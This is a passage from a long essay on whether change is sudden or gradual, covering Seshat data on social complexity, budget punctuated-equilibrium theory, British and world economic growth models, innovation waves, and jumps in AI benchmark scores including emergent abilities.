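Turchin and Gavrilets (2021), in *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, reviewed several analyses of Seshat data and concluded that societies went through periods of apparent stasis interspersed with rapid change. They think the large changes came mostly from contact between polities, through war and competition but also through exchange and selective imitation.

The scores form two clusters, one of small societies and one of large states, which is one reason to suspect stasis. *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) also found two broad types among 271 societies, and divided these into five smaller groups. The Seshat team has suggested that societies spend most of their time in one cluster or the other and move between them quickly.

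But clusters can appear without stasis. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) analysed 285 polities in 30 regions and found the same two clusters. The regional records start at different dates and levels of complexity, and their simulations suggest that these differences probably explain the lower cluster. They could not rule out that large states really tend to settle near the upper one.

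### Size and record keeping

Shin and colleagues were more interested in how the mix of traits changes as the score rises. They used a second weighted sum, which accounts for only 6% of the variation. It is high when a society's writing, texts and money are advanced for its overall score, and low when its population and territory are large for that score. On average, the mix shifts toward size until the complexity score reaches about −2.5, then toward writing, texts and money until about −0.5, then back toward size.

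They call the turning point at −2.5 the Scale Threshold and the one at −0.5 the Information Threshold. In their interpretation, a polity can grow only so far with poor records and simple forms of money. Once these improve, it can grow again, much as aircraft could compete with ships only after they gained enough range to cross the Atlantic.

| Region | Date | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|
| Upper Egypt | about 3600 BC | about −2.5 |
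| Upper Egypt | about 2100 BC | about −0.5 |
| Kansai, Japan | AD 400 | −0.57 |
| Kansai, Japan | AD 500 | 0.20 |
| Kansai, Japan | AD 600 | 1.64 |
| Cahokia, North America | AD 1200 | −2.57 |
| Cuzco, South America | AD 1500 | 0.02 |

Kansai gained 2.2 points in two centuries, while Upper Egypt gained about two points in fifteen centuries. The comparison is rough, because Egypt's central government had broken down by 2100 BC and its score may have been higher earlier. Kansai's rulers could also borrow from China much of what the Egyptians had to invent. By AD 600, they had a palace, a national treasury, and a script and fiscal policies modelled on China's.

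The shifting balance between size and information could also appear without any threshold. A society with no writing or money scores zero on those measures and cannot score less. One that has every type on the coders' list cannot score more. Population has no such ceiling. In this made-up example, size grows at the same pace throughout:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
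| Size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Information minus size | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row falls, rises and falls again, even though better records never made the society grow faster. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the most complex societies may look alike because their measures have ceilings. To show that records made growth possible, researchers would have to find that populations grew faster per century after the Information Threshold than just before it.

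The Americas are the most interesting case for the theory, but also a problem for it. Few societies in the American sample reached the Scale Threshold, so Shin and colleagues infer that they had less need for writing or coins. They suspect that the shortage of animals able to carry people or heavy loads kept these societies small. Cuzco, the Inca capital, is the exception. The Inca had llamas to carry goods, and they kept records on knotted cords called quipus. But Cuzco passed the Information Threshold with a very low score for information relative to its size, so an empire could evidently become very large without the usual kinds of writing or money. The sample also leaves out the Maya, the Aztecs and Teotihuacan, which would test the theory better.

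Shin and colleagues suggest that some states may have collapsed because they outgrew their records and institutions. They consider the Seshat database too small to test this.

### One curve for 23 regions

In *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution*, Wand and Hoyer (2024) asked whether different regions took about the same time to develop complex states. They rescaled the complexity scores to run from 0 to 1 and identified the first century in which each region's score passed a cut-off between the two clusters. They then aligned the regional histories at these crossings and fitted one logistic curve to all of them.

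Twenty-three of 35 regions passed the cut-off. The fitted curve's typical error was about 0.11. When Wand and Hoyer fitted the curve to a random half of the data, it explained 81% of the variation in the other half. Neighbouring centuries in the same region tend to have similar scores, so predicting scores for regions left out entirely would be a harder test. Lining the regions up at the same score also guarantees that their histories match at that point.

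The curve takes about 2,500 years to climb from its lower plateau to its upper one. A logistic curve has no exact beginning or end, however, and a looser definition of the plateaus gives about 4,000 years. Individual regions averaged about 2,200 years. Only two, the Kachi Plain in Pakistan and the middle Yellow River valley in China, took more than 4,000.

This smooth curve can be consistent with Turchin and Gavrilets's description, although the two seem to conflict. If a region climbed in three sudden jumps, each a third of the full range, a straight line through the middle of the steps would have a typical error of about 0.10, slightly less than that of Wand and Hoyer's curve. Pooling regions that jumped in different centuries would also blur the steps into a gradual rise. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that any one region developed gradually.

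Wand and Hoyer also repeated the analysis using only the continuous period in which each region crossed the cut-off. They did this because a conquered region takes on the score of the conquering state and may jump without any local development. They defined continuity in two ways:

- Cultural continuity ended with events such as a new language and ideology, a mass migration or the arrival of ironworking. The continuous periods averaged about twelve centuries.
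- Institutional continuity ended with any major change of government. These periods averaged about five centuries.

Both versions produced curves similar to the original, although the institutional one levelled off much lower because few of its periods reached high scores. The restriction makes sense for studying internal growth, but it removes many of the events most likely to cause a jump, so the similar curves are not evidence against bursts.

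No region completed its rise in complexity within one institutionally continuous period. Wand and Hoyer infer from this that states needed major changes of government to become complex. But the longest continuous period lasted about 1,700 years, so a 2,500-year process would span several governments even if the changes of government did nothing to increase complexity.

Crises also interrupted the climb in many regions, where scores fell sharply and later recovered. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (2021) also reports such reversals, though increases in complexity seem more common than decreases.

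The upper plateau is also partly a product of the data, because the records stop before local industrialisation and the Seshat team chose its measures with pre-modern states in mind. Wand and Hoyer suggest that complexity encourages further complexity until it nears a limit, but they warn that this may describe the data without fully explaining them. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tested possible explanations by comparing 17 predictors in more than 100,000 combinations. The best-supported combination was more productive farming and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. Such inventions could spread quickly between rivals, which is one way neighbouring states might have changed in bursts.

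### How the coding can create steps

Seshat's researchers start a new polity in their data when they see a major political realignment. They divide the Kingdom of France between Charlemagne and Louis XIV into eight polities. If coders give a trait one value for a polity's whole existence, gradual change in that trait can look like stasis followed by a jump when the next polity begins. Similarly, naming extinct species by their form can make change seem to coincide with new species.

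Shin and colleagues' sample has only 414 observations for 285 polities, so it shows little about change within a polity. Each observation describes a whole polity, which causes further jumps when one polity becomes part of another. Iceland has three observations as an independent commonwealth, from AD 1000 to 1200, and one from 1300 as part of a foreign kingdom. The 1300 observation describes a much larger population and territory, even if little had changed on Icelandic farms.

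A reform that took five years and one that took ninety can look equally sudden in data recorded once a century. Gaps of several centuries are also common, and longer gaps make change look slower, as Perreault found for artefacts. If complexity scores followed the same relationship, the same process would appear about half as fast when measured across 300 years as across 100.

Missing data are less of a problem for comparisons between societies. Where a value was unknown or experts disagreed, the Seshat team drew twenty possible values to produce twenty versions of the dataset. Shin and colleagues found that each polity varied much less between versions than polities differed from one another. But early societies have the most missing values, so the start of a region's growth is especially hard to date.

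The analyses also share a source of error, the Seshat database. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research that applies scientific methods to history, lists eight quantitative works on social complexity, six of which use Seshat. Agreement among the analyses is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among studies that use separate data.

### Why policy might stand still

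Government budgets record change every year, and researchers know much more about the decisions behind them than about decisions in early states. In the early 1990s, the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" for a theory of government policy. *Approaches to Macroevolution* argues against such borrowing and for reserving the term for changes in the form of species.

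*Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) starts from the observation that policy usually changes in small steps but occasionally departs sharply from the past. One explanation is that a legislature can debate only a few subjects at once, so it leaves the rest to committees, agencies and interest groups, which mostly make small adjustments. Problems can then build up until a crisis or a campaign brings them to national attention. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) call this disproportionate information processing, because governments underreact to most signals and then react strongly to a few.

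*Institutional friction* is the cost of reaching a decision even after politicians have noticed a problem. They may need a majority in two chambers, a president's signature or the agreement of several parties. In a simple version of the theory, a government acts only when

|need − policy| ≥ C

where C represents the cost of acting. Suppose a programme needs $2 million more each year, and the government acts when the shortfall reaches $10 million. Spending will stay flat for four years and jump by $10 million in the fifth. If C doubles, so do the wait and the jump.

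### The shape of budget changes

To test the theory, Jones and Baumgartner compared yearly budget changes with a bell curve. They reasoned that if governments responded to many small influences with small adjustments, the changes should follow a bell curve, as sums of many independent influences usually do. Long delays followed by large corrections should produce more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would.

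*How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets* describes how researchers took about 60 categories of US federal spending over 50 years, adjusted them for inflation, calculated each category's annual percentage change, and put all the changes in one histogram. Using percentages prevents the largest programmes from dominating the results. The histogram had a tall, narrow peak near zero, few moderate changes and very long tails. Weible, in *Policy Dynamics*, describes a similar pattern in US spending from 1800 to 2004, with a longer tail for increases than for decreases.

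Part of that lopsidedness comes from using percentages. A programme that grows from $10 million to $30 million gains 200%, but if it shrinks back to $10 million it loses only 67%.

In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) extended the comparison to several Western democracies. They found the same general shape under presidential and parliamentary governments and argued that this shape follows a power law. Increases were more punctuated than cuts in most countries, and local budgets were less punctuated than national ones. They attributed the common shape to the way people and organisations process information, and linked differences between countries to their formal institutions.

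The distribution's exact shape is uncertain. Researchers often identify a power law by plotting the size of changes against their frequency on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line, but other heavy-tailed distributions can look nearly straight too. Two members of the 2009 team later warned against relying on such plots in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020). Even if the budget changes don't follow a power law, they still don't fit a bell curve.

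### Is friction the cause?

Friction would produce a peak with long tails, but other processes can too. In a hypothetical government that responds immediately to every change in need, 90% of yearly changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3%. The other 10%, which might include disaster relief or wartime spending, have a standard deviation of 20%. The table compares this mixture with a single bell curve that has the same overall standard deviation, about 7%.

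| Size of yearly change | Mixture without friction | Single bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3% | 63% | 33% |
| 7% to 14% | 4% | 27% |
| More than 20% | 3.2% | 0.4% |

The mixture has the tall peak, the shortage of moderate changes and the long tails, even though nothing delays the government's decisions. Desmarais (2019), in *Punctuated Equilibrium or Incrementalism in Policymaking*, makes a similar objection using real data. He found that possible influences on policy, such as answers to opinion surveys, vary more in some periods than in others. A government that responded to them in small, proportionate steps could therefore fail the bell-curve test.

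A histogram of yearly budget changes also discards their order, so it can't show whether a budget went through a long period of stasis. *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests* (Jones, Zalányi and Érdi, 2014) studies the US budget from 1791 to 2010 with the years in order. It describes exponential growth interrupted by shifts at critical moments, with smaller bends and yearly jumps around the path. Spending that grows exponentially isn't in stasis, so the whole budget looks more like steady growth with occasional jumps than the punctuated pattern the theory describes for individual policies.

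Comparing stages of the policy process comes closest to testing friction directly. Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) studied the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found that changes became more punctuated at later stages, where decisions are harder to make. Passing a law, for example, requires more agreement than introducing a bill. Institutions within each country deal with the same broad set of problems, so differences in those problems are less likely to explain the pattern than they would be in a comparison between countries.

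This is better evidence than the shape of one budget, but the stages also differ in how researchers measure activity. Going from one law to three on a subject is a 200% change, while going from fifty bills to fifty-two is a 4% change, so activities with small counts can look more punctuated for that reason alone. Researchers usually measure punctuation with kurtosis, which gives great weight to extreme values. PoliSciData's *Gini Coefficient Offers Clearer Measure of Punctuated Policy Change* describes a proposal to replace it.

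Friction should also affect the timing of changes. If it holds spending back, the eventual correction should be larger the further spending has fallen behind need. In the mixture above, past delays would have no effect on the size of the next change. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a measure of need that doesn't come from the budget, such as the number of pensioners or unemployed people, and the dates on which the government had a chance to respond.

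## The Industrial Revolution and long-run economic growth

In Britain, output per person rose from about £1,900 a year in 1750 to more than £30,000 today, in 2013 prices. Economic historians disagree about whether this rise began with a jump, a change in growth rate, or neither. Some economists think it is only the steepest part of an acceleration that began in prehistory.

### From take-off to gradual acceleration

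In 1960 the American economist Walt Rostow described a "take-off", in which Britain moved into sustained growth within about twenty years at the end of the eighteenth century. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's estimates of national output, published two years later, seemed to support him. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the growth figures downward. Harley found in *British Industrialization Before 1841* that industry had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates showed, so industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century must have been nearly twice as high as previously thought.

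Much of the revision came from changing how much weight each industry received. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output rose by about 2,200% and iron output by 350%, while most other industries grew by 40% to 200%. An older index had in effect given cotton and iron weights of 12% each, when their true shares were closer to 6% each. If every other industry had doubled its output, the lower weights would give industrial growth of 2.7% a year, instead of 3.5% with the higher ones.

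Economists separate growth in *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to labour, capital and land combined, from growth that comes from using more of those inputs. Antràs and Voth (2000) compare the older and newer estimates in *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution*. All figures are percentages per year.

| Estimate | Output, 1760–1800 | Output, 1801–31 | Productivity, 1760–1800 | Productivity, 1801–31 |
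|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein, building on Deane and Cole | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Crafts and Harley | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Output growth still nearly doubles in the lower row, but population growth explains much of the increase. According to figures from Crafts quoted in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, total output grew by 0.69% a year in 1700–60 and 1.32% a year in 1780–1801, while annual growth in output per person rose only from 0.31% to 0.35%.

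Antràs and Voth checked the low estimates of productivity growth using data on input prices. A more productive economy can pay more for its inputs, so productivity growth should equal the growth of real wages, rents and returns on capital, each weighted by its share of income. They estimated that productivity growth was close to zero from 1770 to 1800 and accelerated somewhat from 1800 to 1830. This is useful support for the low estimates because wages and rents come from separate records. But it does not test the assumptions that both methods share. If markets were uncompetitive or large-scale production had extra advantages, both estimates would be wrong by the same amount.

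The lower estimates have had several critics. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued that national totals hide revolutionary changes, such as regional specialisation and the employment of women and children. Peter Temin argued that if only a few industries such as cotton and iron had improved, Britain should have imported most other manufactured goods, yet it went on exporting them. Crafts and Harley replied with a more flexible model of trade, in which slow progress concentrated in a few industries was compatible with those exports. Later research on employment somewhat raised the estimated growth of output per industrial worker, but *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) still describes a gradual acceleration rather than a take-off.

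### English productivity since 1250

Evidence from 1760 to 1830 alone cannot show whether growth was new, because that depends on what came before. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870, using ten-year averages of population and builders' real wages. These are among the best-recorded economic series for such a long period.

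Their method starts from the fact that land was fixed. When more people worked the same land, each extra worker added less, so wages fell. In the simplest version,

w = φ + a − αl

where w is the logarithm of the real wage, l the logarithm of the number of workers, a the logarithm of productivity, and φ a constant. To find α, they used the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to productivity. Wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s gave α = 0.70. At that value, halving the population raises wages by about 62% even if productivity stays the same. If instead the population grows by half and wages do not fall, productivity must have risen by about 33%.

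England's wages and population were almost the same in 1630 as in 1300, although both had changed greatly in between. This is what would happen if productivity had not changed. Later in the seventeenth century, wages began to exceed what the old relationship implied for a population of that size. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated when this change began and found 1600 to be the most likely decade, though with considerable uncertainty. Their simple model gives a 60% probability that it began before 1640 and a 73% probability that it began before 1680.

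They allowed a second change in growth, for the Industrial Revolution, but fixed it at 1810 in advance. Its size depends heavily on the model:

| Model | Before 1600 | From 1600 to the early 1800s | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, land becoming less important | 0% | 2% | 5% |

These are rates of productivity growth per decade. Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last row because coal made the economy less dependent on land. People, draught animals and firewood all need land to supply energy, whereas a steam engine can burn coal from underground. Coal supplied 84 petajoules of energy in England and Wales in 1700 and 1,689 in 1850, when it made up more than 90% of the total. In their preferred model, a 1% increase in land raised output by 0.54% before industrialisation but by only 0.29% in 1860.

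The change of 1810 thus shrinks from nearly fivefold to two and a half times once the model includes one of its causes. The change was just as real for the people who lived through it, but productivity is whatever growth the other terms leave unexplained, so a more detailed model will usually leave less of it. The preferred estimates are also imprecise, with 95% ranges of 1% to 4% per decade for the middle period and 3% to 8% for the last.

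In Gregory Clark's earlier series, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, but Bouscasse and colleagues find that it rose by 96% between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the disagreement to an error that created a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550 in the better-known version of Clark's series.

Direct estimates of output per person date the changes somewhat later. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2017) fitted straight-line trends to the logarithm of output per person and found growth of 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.84% from 1663 to 1707, 0.27% from 1707 to 1822, and 1.03% from 1822 to 1913. Growth in the late seventeenth century was therefore almost as fast as in the nineteenth. This earlier burst ends close to 1700, when the data switch from England to Great Britain, so its end date is somewhat suspect.

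The dates of the breaks are less certain than the growth rates. Crafts and Mills chose the breaks by eye, guided by earlier historical accounts, and then checked nearby alternatives. Another team used a statistical procedure to choose two breaks in an extended version of the same series, and got 1582 and 1853. Crafts and Mills also tried fitting a smooth, flexible trend instead, but output varied so much from year to year that they could not rule out zero trend growth at the usual level of confidence, even in the nineteenth century.

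Their series contains one clear jump, at the Black Death. Output per person settled about 40% higher afterwards but kept growing at 0.03% a year, the same rate as before. The Industrial Revolution brought a lasting change in the growth rate, with no obvious jump in output at its start. AI Impacts' method could still report a discontinuity there, as it tends to when growth speeds up sharply. If the data had only one figure every ten years, the method would score the first figure after 1822 as 28 years ahead of the previous trend.

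### A sequence of growth modes

England's history is too short to show whether the change after 1600 was unusual for humanity. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as three periods of steady exponential growth, each about a hundred times faster than the one before.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Begins to dominate |
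|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The last date looks odd because the model allows for slow transitions. It combines an old mode of size x with a new one of size y as

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where a larger value of a gives a sharper transition. Hanson estimates that a was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. When a new mode is a tenth of the size of the old one, it contributes less than 1% of the growth rate at the first value and about 45% at the second. Growth then shifts so gradually that the industrial mode's contribution takes about 430 years to go from 10% to 90%. World output doubles roughly every 15 years at present because the transition is only half complete.

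Hanson's model has a sharp transition to farming and a gradual one to industry, though his sequence of modes sounds like a series of jumps. He suggests that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for land and workers, whereas farming and industry complemented each other. By his figures, the 10% to 90% shift to farming took about 2,400 years, which is short only relative to the 224,000 years it took hunters' output to double. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, he notes that each transition took much less time than one doubling in the previous mode.

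Hanson's model missed the data by an average of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This advantage is smaller than it looks because his model has eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola needs only about three, and he had 54 data points, few of them from the hunting era.

He also used the lengths of past modes to estimate when the next would begin. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, a faster mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. None did, but this is only weak evidence against the theory, because two transitions are too few to show how much the length of a mode can vary.

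### Why accelerating growth reaches infinity

The main rival to Hanson's account replaces his growth modes with a feedback loop between population and technology. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that a larger population produces more useful ideas for everybody, since one person's use of an idea leaves it available to everyone else. He also assumed that technology limits how many people the world can feed. New ideas therefore let the population grow, and the larger population produces more ideas. Kremer predicted that for most of history, the population growth rate would rise in proportion to population size.

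A general version of this feedback is

dY/dt = cY^(1+β)

where Y is population or output, c is a constant, and β measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. Kremer's prediction corresponds to β = 1, and ordinary exponential growth to β = 0. Dividing both sides by Y^(1+β) and integrating from a starting value Y₀ gives

1/Y^β = 1/Y₀^β − βct

If β is above zero, the right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at a definite date. At that date Y is infinite. Since the starting growth rate is g₀ = cY₀^β, the time left is

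T = 1/(βg₀)

An economy that starts at 0.1% growth a year with β = 1 reaches infinity in 1,000 years. The first doubling takes 500 years, the second 250, the third 125, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take only 1,000 years in total. With exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so the total has no limit.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and it reached infinity in November 2026. The acceleration stopped because parents began having fewer children as countries grew richer in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so extra output no longer produced extra people. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2% a year and has since fallen by more than half. The number of researchers continued to grow for other reasons, such as longer education, but rising output does not automatically speed up this source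 of growth.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the predictions of such models are highly sensitive to the exponent. If it is slightly below one, growth eventually slows, but if it is slightly above one, output reaches infinity in finite time. That is correct in the very long run, but over a century the difference may be modest. Starting from 3% growth a year, output multiplies about 16 times in a hundred years with an exponent of 0.95, 20 times with an exponent of 1, and 26 times with an exponent of 1.05. Even with an exponent of 1.05, output would take another 567 years after that century to reach infinity. An estimate slightly above one is therefore a poor reason to expect explosive growth soon.

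### Testing the acceleration

Kremer's theory also predicts that among societies that had no technological contact with one another, those with larger starting populations would have advanced faster, and Kremer found that they did. This is better evidence than a curve fitted to world population, because it tests the proposed cause. But there are only a handful of such societies to compare, and the larger ones also had more land and more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

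World population follows the prediction only loosely. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) uses Kremer's population figures, in which the population doubled from 50 to 100 million between 1000 and 500 BC, a rate of about 0.14% a year. From AD 200 to 600 it rose from 190 to 200 million, or 0.013% a year. The later population was about twice as large but grew less than a tenth as fast.

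David Roodman tried to account for such slowdowns in a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. He made chance part of the growth process, so that a bad century lowers the starting point for the next one. A modeller who instead draws a smooth curve and calls every departure from it an error can claim that almost any curve fits. In Roodman's central estimate, world output reached infinity in 2047, though he did not take the infinity literally. He also noted that past slowdowns had ended in bursts of innovation, such as the one that accompanied the European Enlightenment, and that the present one might end the same way.

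That possibility makes the theory hard to refute with a few slow decades, but the gap between predicted and actual growth is already large. At β = 0.5, an economy growing by 3% a year should be growing by 12% a year fifty years later. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* instead describes world growth as roughly constant since 1900. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2021) compares British productivity to a roller-coaster, with peaks in the third quarters of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

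Both readings of world history also depend on ancient data that are partly guesses. Hanson's hunting era has a doubling time of 230,000 years, which follows almost entirely from population estimates of 10,000 two million years ago and 4 million in 10,000 BC. If the first estimate were 100,000, the doubling time would be about 370,000 years. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data for the hunting and early farming eras poor.

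Hanson took most of his output series from Brad De Long, who estimated early income per person from the growth rate of population, assuming that the two rise together. The early figures are therefore not independent measurements of output. The assumption can also fail badly. In English records, real wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440 while plague was cutting the population, so De Long's rule would have produced low income estimates for a time when wages were unusually high.

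Population also responded slowly to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the English population would have taken 116 to 354 years to recover half its loss after a plague. A burst of productivity that lasted a century might therefore barely show in population figures. A smooth population curve could easily miss the several long periods of prosperity that historians describe before industrialisation, including those of Song China and ancient Greece. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* treats the much faster growth of the past two centuries as undisputed. It leaves open whether that growth came from continuous acceleration or a new mode of growth, and the ancient data are too weak to settle the question.

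Even the detailed English estimates, based on six centuries of good wage data, fit both true stasis and the slow early part of an acceleration. World population grew by about 0.6% a decade from 1200 to 1500, which in the simple English model implies productivity growth of 0.4% a decade. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate for England before 1600 was zero, but its range easily includes 0.4%.

### New goods from old ones

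Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, offer another way to get a long flat period and a steep rise from one unchanging process. The group includes Stuart Kauffman, whose fitness landscapes explained early leaps between designs. In their model, people make new goods by modifying or combining the goods they already have. If M is the number of kinds of goods, then in simplified form

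M(next) = M + α₁M + α₂·M(M − 1)/2 + α₃·M(M − 1)(M − 2)/6 + …

The terms count the single goods, pairs and triples that people could try, and each α is the small share that yields something new. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of goods.

Suppose that new kinds of goods come only from combining pairs of existing ones, that one pair in a thousand succeeds at each step, and that people start with 10 kinds. They need about 109 steps to reach 20 kinds, 84 more to reach 100, and only about 20 more to reach 1,000. Growth takes off without any special event. Koppl and colleagues argue that the same process has operated for at least 200,000 years and was certain to produce an industrial revolution eventually.

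With pairs alone, growth is roughly proportional to M², so it follows the same hyperbola as in Kremer's model, with goods in place of people. The model explains why no separate trigger is necessary, but Kremer's already did. Evidence for this model over Kremer's would have to come from correct predictions about something other than the curve.

The model can't predict the date of the take-off. When pairs of goods dominate, the time to take-off is inversely proportional to their success rate, which nobody has measured. Over 200,000 years, a 1% error in that rate moves the take-off by 2,000 years. The model also implies that the take-off should begin wherever people can combine the largest stock of goods, but it gives no reason for that place to be Britain rather than China, which had a far larger population and a long record of invention.

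Patents provide some evidence on the model's predictions for what follows a take-off. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) used the technology codes on US patents from 1790 to 2010 to identify which technologies each invention combined. Most patents combined existing technologies, as the model assumes. But new combinations made up a roughly constant share of patents, and the introduction of new basic technologies slowed sharply. If the number of possibilities had limited invention, new combinations should have become easier and easier to find.

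A likely reason is that people can test only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. A thousand goods make about 500,000 pairs, and ten thousand make about 50 million. If each inventor can try ten pairs a year, the pace of invention depends on the number of inventors in both cases, and the extra pairs make little difference. Explosive growth in simulations of prehistoric toolkits also depended on people trying and remembering every combination. The combinatorial model may therefore describe possible inventions better than actual ones.

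### Do inventions come in waves?

Growth could also come in bursts if major inventions arrived together. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1930s that clusters of innovation drive long waves in the economy, each lasting about half a century. Later economists listed "basic innovations", such as the railway and the telephone, and found apparent clusters.

Even if basic innovations arrive at random, some will cluster. At an average of two a year, about one year in twenty will contain five or more. *Breaking the Waves* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2003) combined earlier lists of innovations into a new series and compared it with random arrival, while letting the average rate change over time. It tested several definitions of clustering, from weak to strong, and the data supported only the weakest, that the yearly counts varied more than chance would allow. The paper concluded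 that advocates of innovation-driven long waves had claimed more than the evidence supported.

Their result is compatible with irregular bursts. It also depends on lists that historians compiled in hindsight, often assigning one famous date to an invention that took decades to develop. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, avoided such lists by comparing the wording of US patents since 1840. They scored a patent highly if it differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones, and called the highest-scoring patents breakthroughs.

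Breakthroughs were especially common in the later nineteenth century, the 1920s and 1930s, and the years since the 1980s. Electricity and transport were prominent in the first period, chemicals and electricity in the second, and computers and communications in the third. This is stronger evidence of uneven invention than the older lists provide, because the measure applies the same rule to every patent. However, three periods of different lengths are too few to establish a regular cycle. The measure can also rise for reasons other than invention, for example when courts allow patents on a new subject such as software and a common vocabulary spreads quickly among those patents.

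The link from waves of invention to waves of growth is weaker still, because the delay between them varies widely. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to British growth before 1800, and about 0.4 points after 1850. Breakthrough patents of the 1920s and 1930s came a few decades before the fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s, while the wave that began in the 1980s has coincided with mostly slow productivity growth. If the delay can be anything from ten years to a century, almost any wave of patents will be followed by a period of faster growth within that range.

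## Measured AI capabilities

Patents and national accounts show the pace of invention over decades. AI developers release new models every few weeks, and researchers test them on *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems with known answers. The results are detailed enough to show individual jumps, but progress in the same year can look sudden on one benchmark and steady on an index that combines many, partly because of the scales researchers use.

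### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts collected 38 trends, including two in AI, and neither of those two had a discontinuity worth ten years of progress. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* found one notable jump in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating of the best program from 1984 to 2018, a 2008 gain worth four years of progress. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner, rated around 800, to superhuman play. The highest human rating is 2,882, so programs gained an average of about 42 points a year.

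Chess ratings use the Elo scale, where the gap between two players predicts their results:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A program rated 200 points below its opponent should score 24%, and one rated 200 points above should score 76%. A program that gains 42 points a year would cover those 400 points in nine and a half years. Ratings can therefore climb steadily for half a century while any one human player goes from usually winning to usually losing within a decade.

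The other trend was the error rate in ImageNet, an annual contest to label images. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of images, while every other team from 2010 to 2012 got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that this was less than ten years ahead of a trend based on only two years of results.

The ten-year threshold was almost impossible for AlexNet to reach. The winning error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points a year, so AlexNet was about three years early. A ten-year discontinuity would have required an error rate below zero, or about 9.7% on a logarithmic scale. Missing the threshold is therefore weak evidence that AlexNet was an ordinary advance.

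### Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability of large language models as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). On their charts, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell smoothly even where performance on tasks jumped.

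Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that a correct answer consists of ten tokens, the small pieces in which a model writes text, and that the model gets no credit unless all ten are right. If its chance of success is the same for every token, its scores will be:

| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
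| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 100% |

The top row rises in equal steps, while the bottom row rises mostly at the end. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that scores for individual tokens changed smoothly and predictably in cases where all-or-nothing scores jumped. The calculation is the same as in Andersson's model of how people pass on long techniques.

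All-or-nothing scoring, shown in the bottom row, can still be the right choice. For example, a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. Schaeffer's argument is about prediction. A researcher who tracked the top row could have predicted the rise in the bottom row.

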